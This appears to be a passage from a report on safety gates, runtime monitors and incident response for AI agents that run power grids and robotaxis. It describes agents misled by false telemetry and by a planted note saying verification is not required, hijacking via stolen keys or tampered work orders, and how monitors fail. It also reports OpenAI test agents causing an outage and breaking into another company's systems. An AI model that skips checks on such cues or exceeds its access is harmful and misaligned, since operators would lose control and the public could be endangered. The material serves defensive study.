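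The gate stops more unsafe requests when it checks the four meters directly than when it feeds their readings into the state estimator, as a control engineer might naturally do. When Xia tuned both methods for the same rate of false refusals, the direct check approved 8 per cent of unsafe requests and the estimator method approved 32 per cent. The estimator blended a few true readings with many false ones, so the false ones still dominated, whereas in the direct check a single meter can block a request.

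Attacks fitted to the new gate raised the share of unsafe requests it approved to 20 per cent.

Independent meters were also less useful against wrong records. Local networks carry power on three separate conductors, called phases, and utilities do not always know which one a customer's equipment uses. When the records placed a solar installation on the wrong phase, the standard gate approved 42 per cent of unsafe requests and the new gate 12 per cent. The gate uses the same records to identify a meter's phase, so it could misinterpret a correct reading. A utility that wants an independent check therefore has to trace the source of each input and of the records used to interpret it.

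### Agents that check for themselves

Xia also replaced the standard source of requests with three Claude models from Anthropic (Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5). They handled requests in 1,500 simulated episodes and did better than expected. Each model could consult the state estimate and the twin, read the independent meters and try out part of a request. The tools labelled each piece of information with its source.

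Without a gate, none of 174 unsafe requests made to the agents under false data led to a voltage violation. Xia had predicted that the agents would fail as the standard gate had, because they received the same false estimate. But the agents read independent meters in 89 to 100 per cent of episodes, noticed that the readings were higher than the estimate, and reduced, refused or escalated the requests. A simple program that relied on the estimate let all 174 through.

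This is a strong result for the agents, although with 174 cases the true failure rate could still be about 2 per cent. It also suggests that language models need not perform as poorly as the smaller models did in the simulated nuclear control room. The tasks differed, though, because the nuclear operators faced an attacker who kept sending new messages, while these agents mainly had to compare two sources of data.

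Because they were cautious, the agents without a gate allowed only 68 to 76 per cent of the extra solar power, even when the data were genuine and the requests safe. The simple program combined with Xia's gate allowed 96 per cent under the same conditions.

The agents could also choose whether to check, and a planted note saying verification was not required sometimes stopped them from checking. Each model handled 29 unsafe requests with the note present. Haiku, the cheapest of the three to run, approved two without reading a meter. Sonnet approved one after reading twelve meters, but none at the point where the voltage would rise most. Opus approved none. Wrong phase records led to violations in four of Haiku's 23 unsafe requests, one of Sonnet's and none of Opus's.

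Writing the checking procedure into the agents' instructions did not clearly help. When the records were wrong, violations fell from four to one for Haiku but rose from one to four for Sonnet and from none to two for Opus. These numbers are too small to rule out chance. Xia suggests that rules simple enough to write in an instruction are cruder than the gate's statistical tests, so an agent that follows them closely may approve something it would have questioned using its own judgement. Xia also applied the gate to the decisions the agents had made without it and found that it would have prevented seven of their eight violations.

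The last trial gave Haiku and Sonnet the gate as a tool. In some episodes using it was optional, and in others the grid accepted only requests that the gate had approved. When the gate was optional, Haiku still used it in 93 per cent of episodes and Sonnet in all of them. Making it compulsory did not reduce violations. Haiku had 10 violations in 164 unsafe requests when the gate was optional and 12 when it was compulsory, and Sonnet had 11 and 14. Both increases could be due to chance. The gate had wrongly approved nearly all of the requests that led to these violations, mostly because of wrong records, so forcing the agents to consult it could not have helped.

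The gate should still be compulsory. False data and a note misled these agents, but nobody had taken them over. Xia also ran a simple program that never consulted the gate. It caused 72 violations in 164 unsafe requests when the gate was optional and none when it was compulsory, because the grid then carried out none of the program's commands. An intruder using an agent's stolen key would behave much more like that program than like Sonnet. Requiring the gate reduced the careful agents' safe solar output by only 2 to 5 percentage points, which seems a reasonable trade-off.

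All of this comes from one family of models on one simulated network, and the attackers did not adapt to the agents' own checks.

### Harmful commands that break no limit

A physical check cannot show whether there is a good reason for a command. Suppose somebody with a stolen key orders a solar farm to cut its output to 20 per cent at noon on a sunny day. No line overloads and the voltage stays normal, so even a check using a perfect digital twin would allow the order. The farm still loses income, and the grid loses power that customers were paying for.

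Blakely (2026), in *Checking DER Commands Against Grid Context Catches Credentialed Attacks Static Checks Miss*, proposes a second check for such cases. It compares each command sent to a distributed energy resource with what operators did under similar conditions in the past. These conditions include nearby voltages, time of day, electricity price, total demand and sunlight. The software finds the 25 most similar past commands to the same type of equipment and rejects the new command if it is too far from their median.

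For the solar farm, the 25 most similar occasions might all be sunny noons with a normal price, when operators let the panels run at full output. An order for 20 per cent output is 80 percentage points below that, so the check rejects it. On a day with too much solar power and a negative price, operators often cut output sharply, and the same order could pass.

Blakely tested this check on two simulated local networks with a year of real Californian price, demand and sunlight data. It blocked 91.7 per cent of harmful commands when an insider misused valid access, and 64.4 per cent when an intruder commanded all the small generators in a zone together. It also blocked 1.28 per cent of legitimate commands. A simpler check, which had learned only the usual senders and values from the same history, blocked none of the harmful commands in these two scenarios and 16.26 per cent of legitimate ones.

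The results were much worse for mild cuts in solar output, which look like normal variation. In a third scenario, consisting mostly of these cuts, the check refused only 3.9 per cent of commands. The check also needs measurements near the equipment. On the larger network, about a quarter of the harmful commands to generators and voltage regulators went to devices with no measurements nearby, and the check let all of these through. Blakely assumed that the intruder could not falsify the measurements or the price, so the check, like a physical gate, can fail if its data are wrong.

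A rare emergency may call for a command that no operator has given before, and a check based on past behaviour might refuse it. The study did not test this further risk. Operators' emergency access should therefore let them override this check too.

A third kind of gate enforces permissions and doesn't check physics or history. In *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin*, Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos (2026) put one between a language model and a simulation of the Greek transmission grid. The model could use only nine listed tools and a limited number of steps. Three of the tools required an operator's approval. Each approval worked once, for one exact request, and expired after five minutes by default. The gate also filled in the results the operator saw with numbers from the grid software, so the model could not invent them.

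These rules held in all 1,416 runs with four different models, including runs with planted instructions and attempts to reuse an old approval. When the researchers removed the gate, the same model went ahead without permission in all 45 runs that needed approval. Enforcing the rules took 12 to 16 milliseconds per request.

This is good evidence that ordinary software can hold an agent to its permissions, but the three restricted tools only ran forecasts and simulations, so it doesn't show that the same would hold for switching real equipment. An operator could also approve a dangerous command by mistake, and a permission gate would let it through, so the gate can supplement a physical check but not replace it.

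The checks differ in speed, which suggests an order for using them together. A utility could check permissions first, since this takes milliseconds, then run the twin, and use the slow meter readings only for commands that the twin places close to a limit. However, each refusal creates work for the person who investigates it, so even a low error rate adds up. At Blakely's rate of 1.28 per cent, an agent that sent 1,000 legitimate commands a day would cause about 13 false refusals, and Blakely doubts that a busy network could use the check without adjusting it first.

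## How can a vehicle stay safe when its AI cannot be trusted?

A vehicle can stay safe if a simpler controller, which engineers can verify, overrules the AI before a bad decision causes a crash. In one simulation, this design prevented every collision but often stopped the car unnecessarily. Waymo describes a similar check on its own cars but gives no measurements of how well it works.

A safety gate on the grid can simply block a command, because leaving a breaker as it is usually does no harm. A moving car still needs steering and braking after its safety system blocks a command, so that system must have a fallback action ready.

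### A simple controller that can overrule a complex one

Engineers call this design the simplex architecture. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts. A high-performance controller does the normal driving, but nobody can guarantee that it is safe. A safe controller does much less, and is simple enough that engineers can prove how it behaves. A monitor selects which of the two controls the vehicle. Engineers originally used the design to test new controllers on safety-critical equipment and to update control software while it ran.

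In a car, the AI proposes a movement, and the monitor checks whether the safe controller could still prevent a crash afterwards. If so, the car carries out the proposal; otherwise, the safe controller takes over while there is still room to brake.

Like the grid's safety gate, the monitor works without determining why a proposal is dangerous. The design protects against a hijacked AI only if the attacker cannot change the monitor or the safe controller. If a single software update can rewrite the AI, the monitor and the safe controller, whoever controls the updates can remove the protection.

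Testing the AI more thoroughly is not a full substitute. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) puts human drivers' fatality rate at about one per million hours of driving. To show that a car is a thousand times safer, a company would need to drive about 30 billion miles, and repeat them after every change to the planning software. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) reports less than 1 per cent of that distance.

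The monitor can leave the AI in control only in situations from which the safe controller could provably recover. If engineers can prove recovery in only a few situations, the monitor has to intervene early and often. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) presents a design for mobile robots that reduces this problem. It recalculates the situations from which recovery is provable as conditions change, and chooses among several safe controllers. The design stayed safe when the researchers introduced faults and when the main controller had learned by imitation.

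### How much distance is enough?

A monitor needs a precise rule for when to intervene. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, who worked at the driving-technology company Mobileye, proposed a set of such rules under the name Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). For one car following another, the smallest safe gap is

d = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + a ρ)² / (2 b_min) − v_f² / (2 b_max)

or zero if the result is negative. Here v_r is the speed of the rear car, v_f is the speed of the front car and ρ is the time the rear car takes to respond. The rule assumes that the rear car accelerates by at most a during that time and then brakes at a rate of at least b_min, while the front car brakes at a rate of at most b_max.

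Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (72 kilometres an hour), with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 3, b_min = 4 and b_max = 8 metres per second squared. Then

d = 10 + 0.375 + 57.8 − 25 ≈ 43 metres.

In the worst case, the rear car covers about 10 metres before it responds, and by then it is going 21.5 metres per second. It needs another 58 metres to stop, while the front car stops in 25, so the gap between them must be at least about 43 metres.

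When the gap falls below d, the rear car has ρ seconds to respond and must then brake at b_min or harder until it has stopped or the gap is safe again. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car that always does this will never hit the car in front, as long as the front car brakes no harder than b_max and does not reverse. Two cars approaching each other both need room to stop, so with the same numbers and both braking at 4 metres per second squared, they need a gap of about 136 metres.

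Hasuo (2022) explains in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* that RSS is more about turning safety into checkable conditions than about how to drive. A monitor can therefore apply these conditions to any planner, even one that nobody fully understands.

### What the distance rule misses

The proof depends on its assumptions about braking. If the front car in the example brakes at 10 metres per second squared instead of 8, the safe gap is 48 metres, so a car following at 43 metres is too close. If the road is wet and the rear car brakes at only 3 instead of 4, the safe gap is 62 metres. The rule could assume that the front car might stop instantly, which would raise the gap to 68 metres, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues warn that this would prevent normal traffic flow. They want regulators to set the assumed values.

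Wrong measurements are a more serious problem for a car under attack. Suppose the front car is moving at 10 metres per second but the sensors report 20. The safe gap is then 62 metres, but the monitor would accept 43. If the car's software does not detect the front car at all, the monitor has no gap to check. The grid's safety gate has the same weakness, and the remedy is similar. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call for at least two independent sensing systems that can each detect any object. A monitor that relies on the AI's interpretation of the camera image for distances adds little protection against a misled AI.

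The following-distance formula also covers only vehicles in a lane. RSS has separate rules for pedestrians, junctions and places the car cannot see into, and these need their own assumptions about what people will do. RSS aims only to ensure that the car does not cause a crash, because no rule can protect it from every mistake by others. For example, a car surrounded by traffic on a motorway cannot stop another driver from hitting it.

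### What happened in simulation

*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of a simplex design in a simulated car. A learned model drove the car while a separate safety layer looked for obstacles with lidar, a laser scanner that measures distance. The safety layer used a conventional geometric method instead of machine learning. Its designers can prove that it detects any obstacle above a minimum height, which increases with distance.

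That guarantee also limits the car's speed. If the layer is certain to detect a particular obstacle only within 40 metres, and the car takes half a second to respond and then brakes at 4 metres per second squared, its maximum safe speed is 16 metres per second (58 kilometres an hour). At that speed, it would travel 8 metres before braking and 32 while braking.

To imitate a failure of the AI, the researchers recorded its driving on an empty road and replayed the same actions with an obstacle present. They ran each combination ten times.

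| System | Collisions, obstacle in the car's lane | Routes completed, obstacle beside the lane |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| AI with a strict safety layer | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| AI with a safety layer that also uses the AI's lane markings | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

The strict layer prevented every collision, but it braked to a stop in nine of the ten runs where the obstacle was not in the way. The third system used the AI's estimate of the lane boundaries to tell whether an obstacle was in the way. When the obstacle was in the next lane, the system usually only released the accelerator.

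In a second simulator, the safety layer could report an obstacle to the planner as well as override it. The planner then found a way past the obstacle in 29 of 39 runs. It succeeded only when it changed lanes early enough.

Each test had only ten runs, so the proof behind the safety layer is stronger evidence than the zeros in the table. But the proof assumes that the sensors work and that obstacles stand still or move away from the car. It would not cover a pedestrian stepping into the road or an attacker who falsifies the lidar readings.

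The design is also less suitable for protecting against hijacking because it uses the AI's lane markings. Bansal and colleagues show that the guarantee holds if only obstacle detection fails, and argue that a car with faulty lane detection would be in danger anyway. This is reasonable for accidental faults, because two rarely happen together. But a hijacker who controlled the AI could hide an obstacle and shift the reported lane boundary at the same time.

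Suppose a lane error alone causes a failure 20 per cent of the time, a missed obstacle does so 90 per cent of the time, and half of lane errors mislead the safety layer that uses lane markings (all invented figures). With both errors present, their formulas give a 92 per cent chance of failure for the AI alone, 20 per cent with the strict layer and 56 per cent with the layer that uses lane markings. This last design is more convenient than the strict layer and safer than having no layer, but it gives up much of the protection.

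### How Waymo checks its planner

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a large AI model that uses camera, radar and lidar readings to plan the car's path. The model also produces structured information, such as a list of nearby objects and the road layout, which makes its decisions easier to check. According to Waymo, a separate onboard validation layer checks each path against physical limits and traffic laws before the car follows it, and acts as a "hard backstop" if a path breaks a limit or risks a collision.

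Some of Waymo's competitors rely on a single model that turns camera images directly into steering commands. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's head of onboard software, argued against this approach in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), saying that even the best AI models "still hallucinate".

Waymo's validation layer resembles the simplex architecture, but it is based on AI, so its behaviour is probably much harder to prove than that of a simple braking controller. It also may not be fully independent, because in the 2025 description the same part of the model generates both the car's path and signals for validating that path. If the layer depends heavily on those signals, one error could affect both the path and the check.

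Neither document reports how many dangerous paths the layer blocks or how many safe ones it refuses. The company reports 90 per cent fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers over its first 127 million driverless miles. This is good evidence about the whole system in ordinary traffic, but it does not show how much the validation layer contributes or how that layer would perform against an attacker.

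A misleading printed sign could affect Waymo's cars through their vision-language model, which was trained with Google's Gemini. Waymo says such models are too slow for real-time control, and this one gives the driving system hints about unusual scenes. If a vehicle is on fire ahead, for example, it might prompt the car to take another route. A sign that misled the model would therefore not control the brakes directly, but it might cause a detour or an unnecessary stop, and there would be no reason for a collision check to block either.

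A closed lane may be empty, so a path through it can pass every test for collisions. The vehicle's safety check therefore also needs reliable information about which roads are closed. Recent failures show this gap. Popa (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* that California banned Waymo from its freeways in November 2026 after the company's cars entered construction zones. Waymo then paused freeway rides in every market. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, describes the recall that followed, which concerned closed freeway lanes and junctions where people direct traffic. One car had tried to drive past a moving police roadblock.

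Research on runtime checks has mostly focused on avoiding collisions and staying within the drivable area, according to *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026). The paper's framework instead checks whether a high-level command would take the vehicle into a restricted area or leave it unable to finish its trip. This matters if someone hijacks the agent that assigns trips, because the agent could send the car to the wrong place without making it drive unsafely.

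### Staff suggest and the car decides

Remote staff usually only advise a vehicle, and its driving system can reject the advice, according to replies to Senator Markey from seven developers, including the driverless-truck maker Aurora (2026). Waymo gives the example of a car that delayed taking a suggested route because a cyclist was about to cross it.

Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro and Zoox say their staff cannot drive a vehicle remotely. At Waymo, the team that can move a stopped car may only prompt it to move onto the shoulder of a fast road, at 2 miles an hour and with fixed steering angles. As of February, the team had done this only in training. Tesla's staff can, as a last resort, take direct control of a stopped car and drive it at up to 10 miles an hour, after the system has checked the connection and the car's condition.

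Such limits protect people even if somebody steals a staff account, provided that the car itself enforces them. At 10 miles an hour, a car has about 5 per cent of the kinetic energy it has at 45 miles an hour, but it could still injure a pedestrian or block a junction.

The companies also authenticate commands. May Mobility requires the vehicle and the sender to prove their identities to each other, and its system rejects expired commands. Waymo and Tesla require staff to use a physical device as well as a password. Waymo also restricts each account to the tasks its holder has qualified for. These measures would not stop a hijacked agent with a valid account, so the main protection against one would be the car's ability to refuse bad advice.

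How reliably cars refuse dangerous advice is uncertain. Waymo says it tests this in every software release, but the Office of Senator Markey reports that a federal investigation of an incident involving a Waymo casts doubt on the companies' claim that their cars would ignore such advice. An outside team could test the claim by sending bad suggestions to the cars on a closed track and publishing how many the cars accept.

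A car that rejects all advice from remote staff is hard to hijack remotely, but somebody may have to go out and move it. Smith raised the possibility that during San Francisco's blackout, the cars would not accept any suggestion that remote staff could make.

### Updates and outside connections

A software update can change the AI, the monitor and the limits on remote staff at once, so it needs more protection than a single command. A digital signature lets the car check that an update came from the company and that nobody has altered it since, but it does not show that the update is safe. If an attacker hijacked an agent with authority to sign releases, the car would accept a harmful update as genuine.

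Releasing updates in stages limits the damage from a bad update, provided the fault appears during the trial. If a company with 4,000 cars installs an update on 1 per cent of them first, a serious fault reaches 40 cars before the company decides whether to continue. Waymo says it deploys an improved driving system only once its safety framework has confirmed the absence of unreasonable risk. That is a sensible check for honest mistakes, but a company also has to protect the test results and the final release from tampering.

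The safe controller should have its own signing key and a separate approval process. Because it is simple, it should rarely need updates, so stricter approval would be little burden.

Engineers can also separate driving functions from the entertainment system and from telematics, the equipment that exchanges data with the company's servers. Both systems handle data from outside the car but don't need to operate the brakes. A gateway between the networks can, for example, let through a new destination but block anything that resembles a braking command. The remote attack on a Jeep in 2015 showed the need for this separation.

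Complete separation is difficult in a robotaxi because its driving system needs maps, trip assignments and sometimes advice from outside. The safe controller doesn't need these, and if it can work with only its own sensors and the brakes, engineers can leave it disconnected from the outside during normal driving.

### When stopping is the problem

Braking to a stop is the easiest fallback to verify, because the safe controller mainly has to detect what is ahead. Pulling over is harder to verify because the car has to find a suitable place and a gap in the traffic, and it may need the AI's help to do so. A fallback simple enough to trust is therefore likely to leave the car in a traffic lane.

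For one car, this may be an acceptable minimal risk condition. For a fleet, it can be a serious problem, as the stoppage in Wuhan showed. A cautious monitor adds to the risk because it may stop cars needlessly. Waymo's cars were driving about 4 million miles a week in February 2026. If a monitor stopped a car needlessly once every 10,000 miles, the fleet would make about 57 such stops a day. Spread over several cities, these would be a nuisance, but a shared cause, such as a storm or false data sent to every car, could stop hundreds of cars at once.

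Some developers try to avoid stopping in the lane. Waymo says in its letter that its cars can keep driving without a connection until they find an appropriate place to pull over. Aurora's trucks are designed to carry out a safe manoeuvre, such as leaving the freeway, if nobody answers a request for help. This is a good response when the driving system still works, but a poor one when that system may be compromised, because the car would still depend on it to reach a safe place. A vehicle therefore needs at least two fallbacks, which are to drive on and park when only the connection has failed, and to brake under the safe controller when the AI's driving is dangerous.

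Companies can also manage the fleet as a whole. During San Francisco's blackout, Waymo told its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to its depots in waves so that they would not add to the congestion. Zoox monitors how busy its remote staff are and makes fewer robotaxis available when the staff are overloaded. Reducing the number of cars in service limits how many can get stuck, but the company has to do it before requests to remote staff pile up. Smith recommends planning for failures that happen together, including lost communications, overwhelmed remote staff and too few crews to retrieve the cars.

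California now requires some of these measures. Under rules described in the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), local emergency officials can order driverless vehicles out of an area, and companies must direct their fleets to leave within two minutes. The order works only if the cars can still drive and receive messages. Because one order can move many vehicles at once, companies also need to verify that it is genuine.

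The same rules require companies to give emergency crews access to a manual override. If the override works without the company's servers, a firefighter can move a stopped car even when the AI, the connection and the remote staff have all failed. Crews have to move the cars one at a time, so clearing a whole city would take much longer than clearing a path for an ambulance.

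## How would an operator notice a hijacked agent, cut it off and keep running?

An operator would probably notice a hijacked agent by comparing its actions with records the agent cannot edit, because each action may look reasonable on its own. Cutting the agent off is fairly easy if all its commands pass through a gateway. Keeping the system running without it can be harder, especially if staff no longer do its work or if cars on the road depend on it.

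### Testing before use

To recognise a hijacking, a utility first has to know how its agent normally behaves and where it fails. CESER, the US Department of Energy's cybersecurity office, has built two testbeds for this with Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. The department's *CESER and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory Launch AI Testbed* (2026) describes one of them, Mjölnir, which opened in April. Utilities, suppliers and researchers upload a model and run attacks on it to learn how likely it is to behave unsafely or expose sensitive data. They can also compare it with other models.

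An agent's behaviour also depends on its instructions, tools and surroundings. Stormbreaker, announced in July, extends Mjölnir to cover these. The US Department of Energy's *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026) describes two approaches.

In configuration transfer, testers change one or more parts of the set-up and measure the effect. Suppose an agent resists a tampered work order in 95 of 100 runs. Testers then add a tool for searching suppliers' documents and change nothing else. If the agent now resists in only 80 of 100 runs, the new tool is the likely cause of the drop.

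Changing one part at a time requires few tests but can miss harmful combinations. With three versions each of the instructions, prompts, skills, tools and environment, it takes 11 set-ups, whereas testing every combination takes 243. Combinations may well matter. In the simulated nuclear plant, the same guardrails appeared to help one model but not the other, although chance could explain the difference.

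In limit discovery, testers make a scenario harder until the model fails. For the example town, they might start with an honest work order and all three lines in service, then take one line out for repair, add a misleading note and finally corrupt a measurement. Staff can learn from the point of failure when to stop relying on the agent, which they can't learn from an overall pass mark.

Testers need to run each step many times because a language model's behaviour varies from run to run. An agent that fails 5 per cent of the time has a 60 per cent chance of getting through ten runs without a failure. Testers would need about 60 clean runs to be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below 5 per cent.

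Neither announcement reports results, so the testbeds do not yet provide public evidence of how well grid agents resist attack. Published benchmarks mostly measure competence. *PowerBench* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses invented records for an imaginary power system with 761 devices and almost 25,000 operating documents. The best model scored 74.2 per cent. *PowerAgentBench-SS* (2026) asks agents to find pairs of equipment failures that would overload a small grid, and tests their claims with hidden engineering checks. It also examines whether agents stop looking too early.

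These benchmarks help explain why a hijacking is hard to notice, although they do not test resistance to it. If an agent already gets a quarter of difficult questions wrong, one more wrong answer will not attract much attention.

CISA advises operators to test an AI system on dedicated equipment first, then on realistic systems outside production, and only then in production. Operators can use the logs from these tests as the first record of the agent's normal behaviour.

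### What might give a hijacked agent away

CISA recommends listing every AI component and every system that relies on one, and logging their inputs and outputs. Because the agent has its own identity in the logs, an operator can see which actions someone took in its name. The Australian Signals Directorate adds that agents should not be able to write to these logs, and that several independent monitoring systems should check the agents' own reports.

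Suppose the agent's own record contains one switching request, at 14:03, but the gateway's log also contains one at 14:05 under the same identity. The missing entry suggests that somebody else is using the agent's key or has altered its software. If both records contain the 14:05 request, the agent probably sent it, and investigators should look at what the agent had just read.

CISA also wants operators to maintain a known good state, a verified description of how the system should be. For an agent, this could cover its instructions, permissions, model and tool versions, and the settings of the equipment it controls. Software can compare the live system with this description every night and raise an alarm about any unapproved change, even if the agent still seems to behave normally.

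Other alarms respond to unusual behaviour. One method that CISA mentions, statistical process control, flags values far outside their usual range. Suppose an agent makes an average of 40 proposals per shift, with a standard deviation of 6. An alarm set three standard deviations above the average goes off when the agent makes more than 58. This alarm would catch an agent that floods the control room with proposals, but not one that makes a single harmful proposal among 39 normal ones.

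A plausible harmful action is hard to spot because little about it looks unusual. The tampered work order leads a known agent to make a familiar request for a sensible reason, and the request is dangerous only because of the state of the other lines. Blakely's check of commands against past behaviour missed most mild cuts in solar output for a similar reason.

An alarm that relied on the same false telemetry as the agent would probably fail to go off, much as the standard safety gate in *Agreement Is Not Assurance* let nearly all unsafe requests through. The Australian Signals Directorate also notes that identical prompts can lead an agent to different actions, so alarms have to tolerate some variation, and a hijacker can exploit this.

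It therefore makes sense to monitor what an agent reads and which tools it uses, as well as its commands. If a grid agent suddenly opens files about another district, staff can look into why it needed them, perhaps before it has done any harm. Small oddities can come before serious trouble even without an outside attacker. OpenAI reports that its own test agents communicated in unexpected ways in May 2026, caused an outage in early July and later broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. It says it then began to centralise its incident response.

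### Cutting the agent off

Staff need an option between ignoring an uncertain alarm and shutting the agent down. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends rules that automatically restrict an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. Such rules might suspend a grid agent's ability to send commands after an unusual file request, and block its identity completely if a command is missing from the agent's own record. These restrictions do not open or close any breakers, so a false alarm causes little disruption if staff can take over the work.

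The gateway should block the agent's commands first, because this takes effect immediately and does not need the agent's cooperation. Staff can then cancel its keys, unused approvals and scheduled commands. They also have to look for any other agents it started. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that operators cannot always see these, and recommends regularly comparing the registry of approved agents with those actually running.

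If a supplier hosts the agent, the operator may not be able to shut it off. CISA advises operators to use contracts that specify when AI features can be disabled and give the operator control over those features.

Stopping the agent does not undo the commands it has already sent. In the earlier battery example, the agent could add 15 megawatts of charging before someone cut it off, and the batteries might keep charging at that rate. One solution is to give each setting an expiry time, after which the battery returns to its normal schedule. The expiry times should be staggered, since thousands of batteries changing their demand at once could disturb the grid.

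### Running without it

CISA recommends failsafe mechanisms that return an AI-enabled process to conventional automation or manual control. It advises operators to set their own thresholds for this return, such as a minimum level of AI performance or safety, and to include in their incident plans ways to bypass or replace the AI.

A performance threshold works well for a model that gradually becomes less accurate. It is much less useful against a hijacker, who can let the agent work normally until the attack. Operators therefore need a separate rule for taking the agent out of service when there is good evidence of tampering, however well it is performing.

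Conventional software can take over simple jobs, such as charging batteries on a fixed schedule, but jobs that involve reading and judgement usually go back to people. Without its outage agents, California's grid operator, CAISO, would again have 40 hours of reviewing a day, a full shift for five analysts.

If those analysts have moved to other jobs or are out of practice, removing the agent could itself cause harm. Hurried reviewers might approve an outage that leaves a town without enough working lines. Postponing non-urgent outages until the reviewers catch up would be safer, although some equipment would then wait longer for maintenance. A utility can test its plan by switching off the agent for an occasional shift and measuring how much work staff complete and how many errors they make.

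A robotaxi has no driver who can take over. In Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*, vehicle safety expert Philip Koopman says, "If you have thousands of robotaxis that stop, you have a problem". If the hijacked agent only assigns trips, the company can disconnect it, stop accepting passengers and let cars finish their current journeys. If the driving software itself is compromised, continuing may be more dangerous than stopping, and the cars need the separate safe controller described earlier.

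### How long a real shutdown took

Waymo's response to San Francisco's blackout on 20 December 2025 shows how long it can take to withdraw a fleet, even when nobody has hijacked it. The table combines Waymo's timeline with later times from Mission Local (2025), which reports that a spokesperson announced the suspension a little after 7 p.m. and that the fleet returned to the roads the next afternoon.

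| Stage | Approximate times | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| From the first dark signals to the surge in requests | Noon to 5 p.m. | 5 hours |
| From the surge to the suspension | 5 p.m. to 5:55 p.m. | 55 minutes |
| From the suspension to the announcement | 5:55 p.m. to just after 7 p.m. | More than an hour |
| From the suspension to the return of service | 5:55 p.m. to the next afternoon | At least 18 hours |

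Other accounts give different times. Hoodline (2025) puts the suspension itself at 7:21 p.m., perhaps because the public learned of it then. ThaiCERT's *Waymo Temporarily Suspends Service After Power Outage in San Francisco* (2025) gives about 1:09 p.m. as the time of the power failure, an hour after Waymo's first dark signal. With differences this large, an investigator could not tell whether an agent's command caused a fault or responded to it, so operators need to keep their systems' clocks synchronised.

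Hoodline also reports that San Francisco's mayor called Waymo executives to ask them to remove the cars immediately. People outside a company can notice a problem before its managers decide what to do, so emergency services need a direct line to someone with authority to withdraw the fleet. In a hijacking, the decision could take longer, because the company would not know at first why its cars were misbehaving.

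### Restoring the system

Staff should revoke every key the agent held or could have read. They should issue replacements only after removing the intruder's access, because the intruder may otherwise copy the new keys too.

Staff should then check every setting the agent changed. The gateway's log lists the changes, and the known good state shows the earlier settings. Staff should use a copy of that state saved before the first suspicious action, which may have happened weeks before the alarm.

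Operators should not automatically reverse everything the agent did. Some of its actions may have been correct, and the grid will have changed since. For example, a repair crew may now be working on a line that the agent opened a week ago. Each reversal therefore needs the same checks and approval as any other command.

The Australian Signals Directorate recommends keeping earlier versions of an agent so that operators can return to one known to behave well. That may not be enough if the attacker's instructions are in a work order or the agent's stored memory, because the restored agent could read and follow them again. Staff need to remove those instructions too. The agent should then restart with read-only permission and regain its other permissions after passing the tests again.

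### Finding the cause and reporting it

Before cleaning anything, staff should save the agent's memory, its instructions, the documents it read, the versions of its model and tools, and the logs of every connected system. They usually have time to do this once the gateway has blocked the agent. It may be harder when several agents worked together, because fragmented logs can hide which one caused an error, as the Australian Signals Directorate warns.

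Investigators can test whether the suspicious work order caused the agent's action by running a copy of the agent on a simulated grid 20 times with the order and 20 times without it. A single rerun proves little, because the agent may act differently each time. If the copy sends a request to open the line in 18 runs with the order and in none without it, the order is the likely cause. Stormbreaker's configuration transfer uses the same method, but before an incident.

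The Australian Signals Directorate recommends Causal Analysis using System Theory (CAST), a method that looks for causes across the whole system. In the town example, investigators would not only find the tampered document but also ask why the work-order system accepted a false order and why nobody noticed that another line was out.

The operator should report the incident to the authorities, within any legal deadlines, and to the agent's supplier, whose other customers may be running the same compromised software. It should not wait until it is sure of the cause. A routine report from the smaller Polish heat plant, for example, allowed CERT Polska to connect the failure there with the other attacks.

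## What do law and standards require?

Laws on power grids and vehicles mostly treat an AI agent as ordinary software. They regulate who can access it, how its suppliers change it and when its operator must report an attack. The EU's AI Act comes closest to addressing hijacking, by requiring high-risk systems to resist outsiders who try to alter their behaviour. That requirement starts in December 2027 and may not cover an agent that only recommends actions.

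| Rules | Who must comply | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| NERC's cybersecurity standards | Owners and operators of the North American high-voltage grid | In force, with some newer versions approved for later dates |
| EU NIS2 directive | Medium-sized and large companies in energy and other sectors | In force through national laws |
| EU electricity cybersecurity code | Companies that could disturb power flows between countries | In force, with duties starting in stages |
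| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Suppliers and users of the AI system | Adopted, but not applying until December 2027 |
| UN Regulations 155 and 156 | Vehicle manufacturers | In force in the countries that apply them |
| UN regulation on automated driving | Vehicle manufacturers | Adopted in June 2026, not yet in force |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Developers and operators | Passed, with the full system planned for 2027 |
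| US connected-vehicle rule | Importers and manufacturers | Software ban applies from model year 2027, hardware ban from 2030 |
| China's GB 44495 and GB 44496 | Vehicle manufacturers | In force for new models, from 2028 for existing ones |
| IEC 62443, ISO/SAE 21434, ISO 21448 and UL 4600 | Nobody, unless a law or contract requires them | Voluntary |

### Grids in North America

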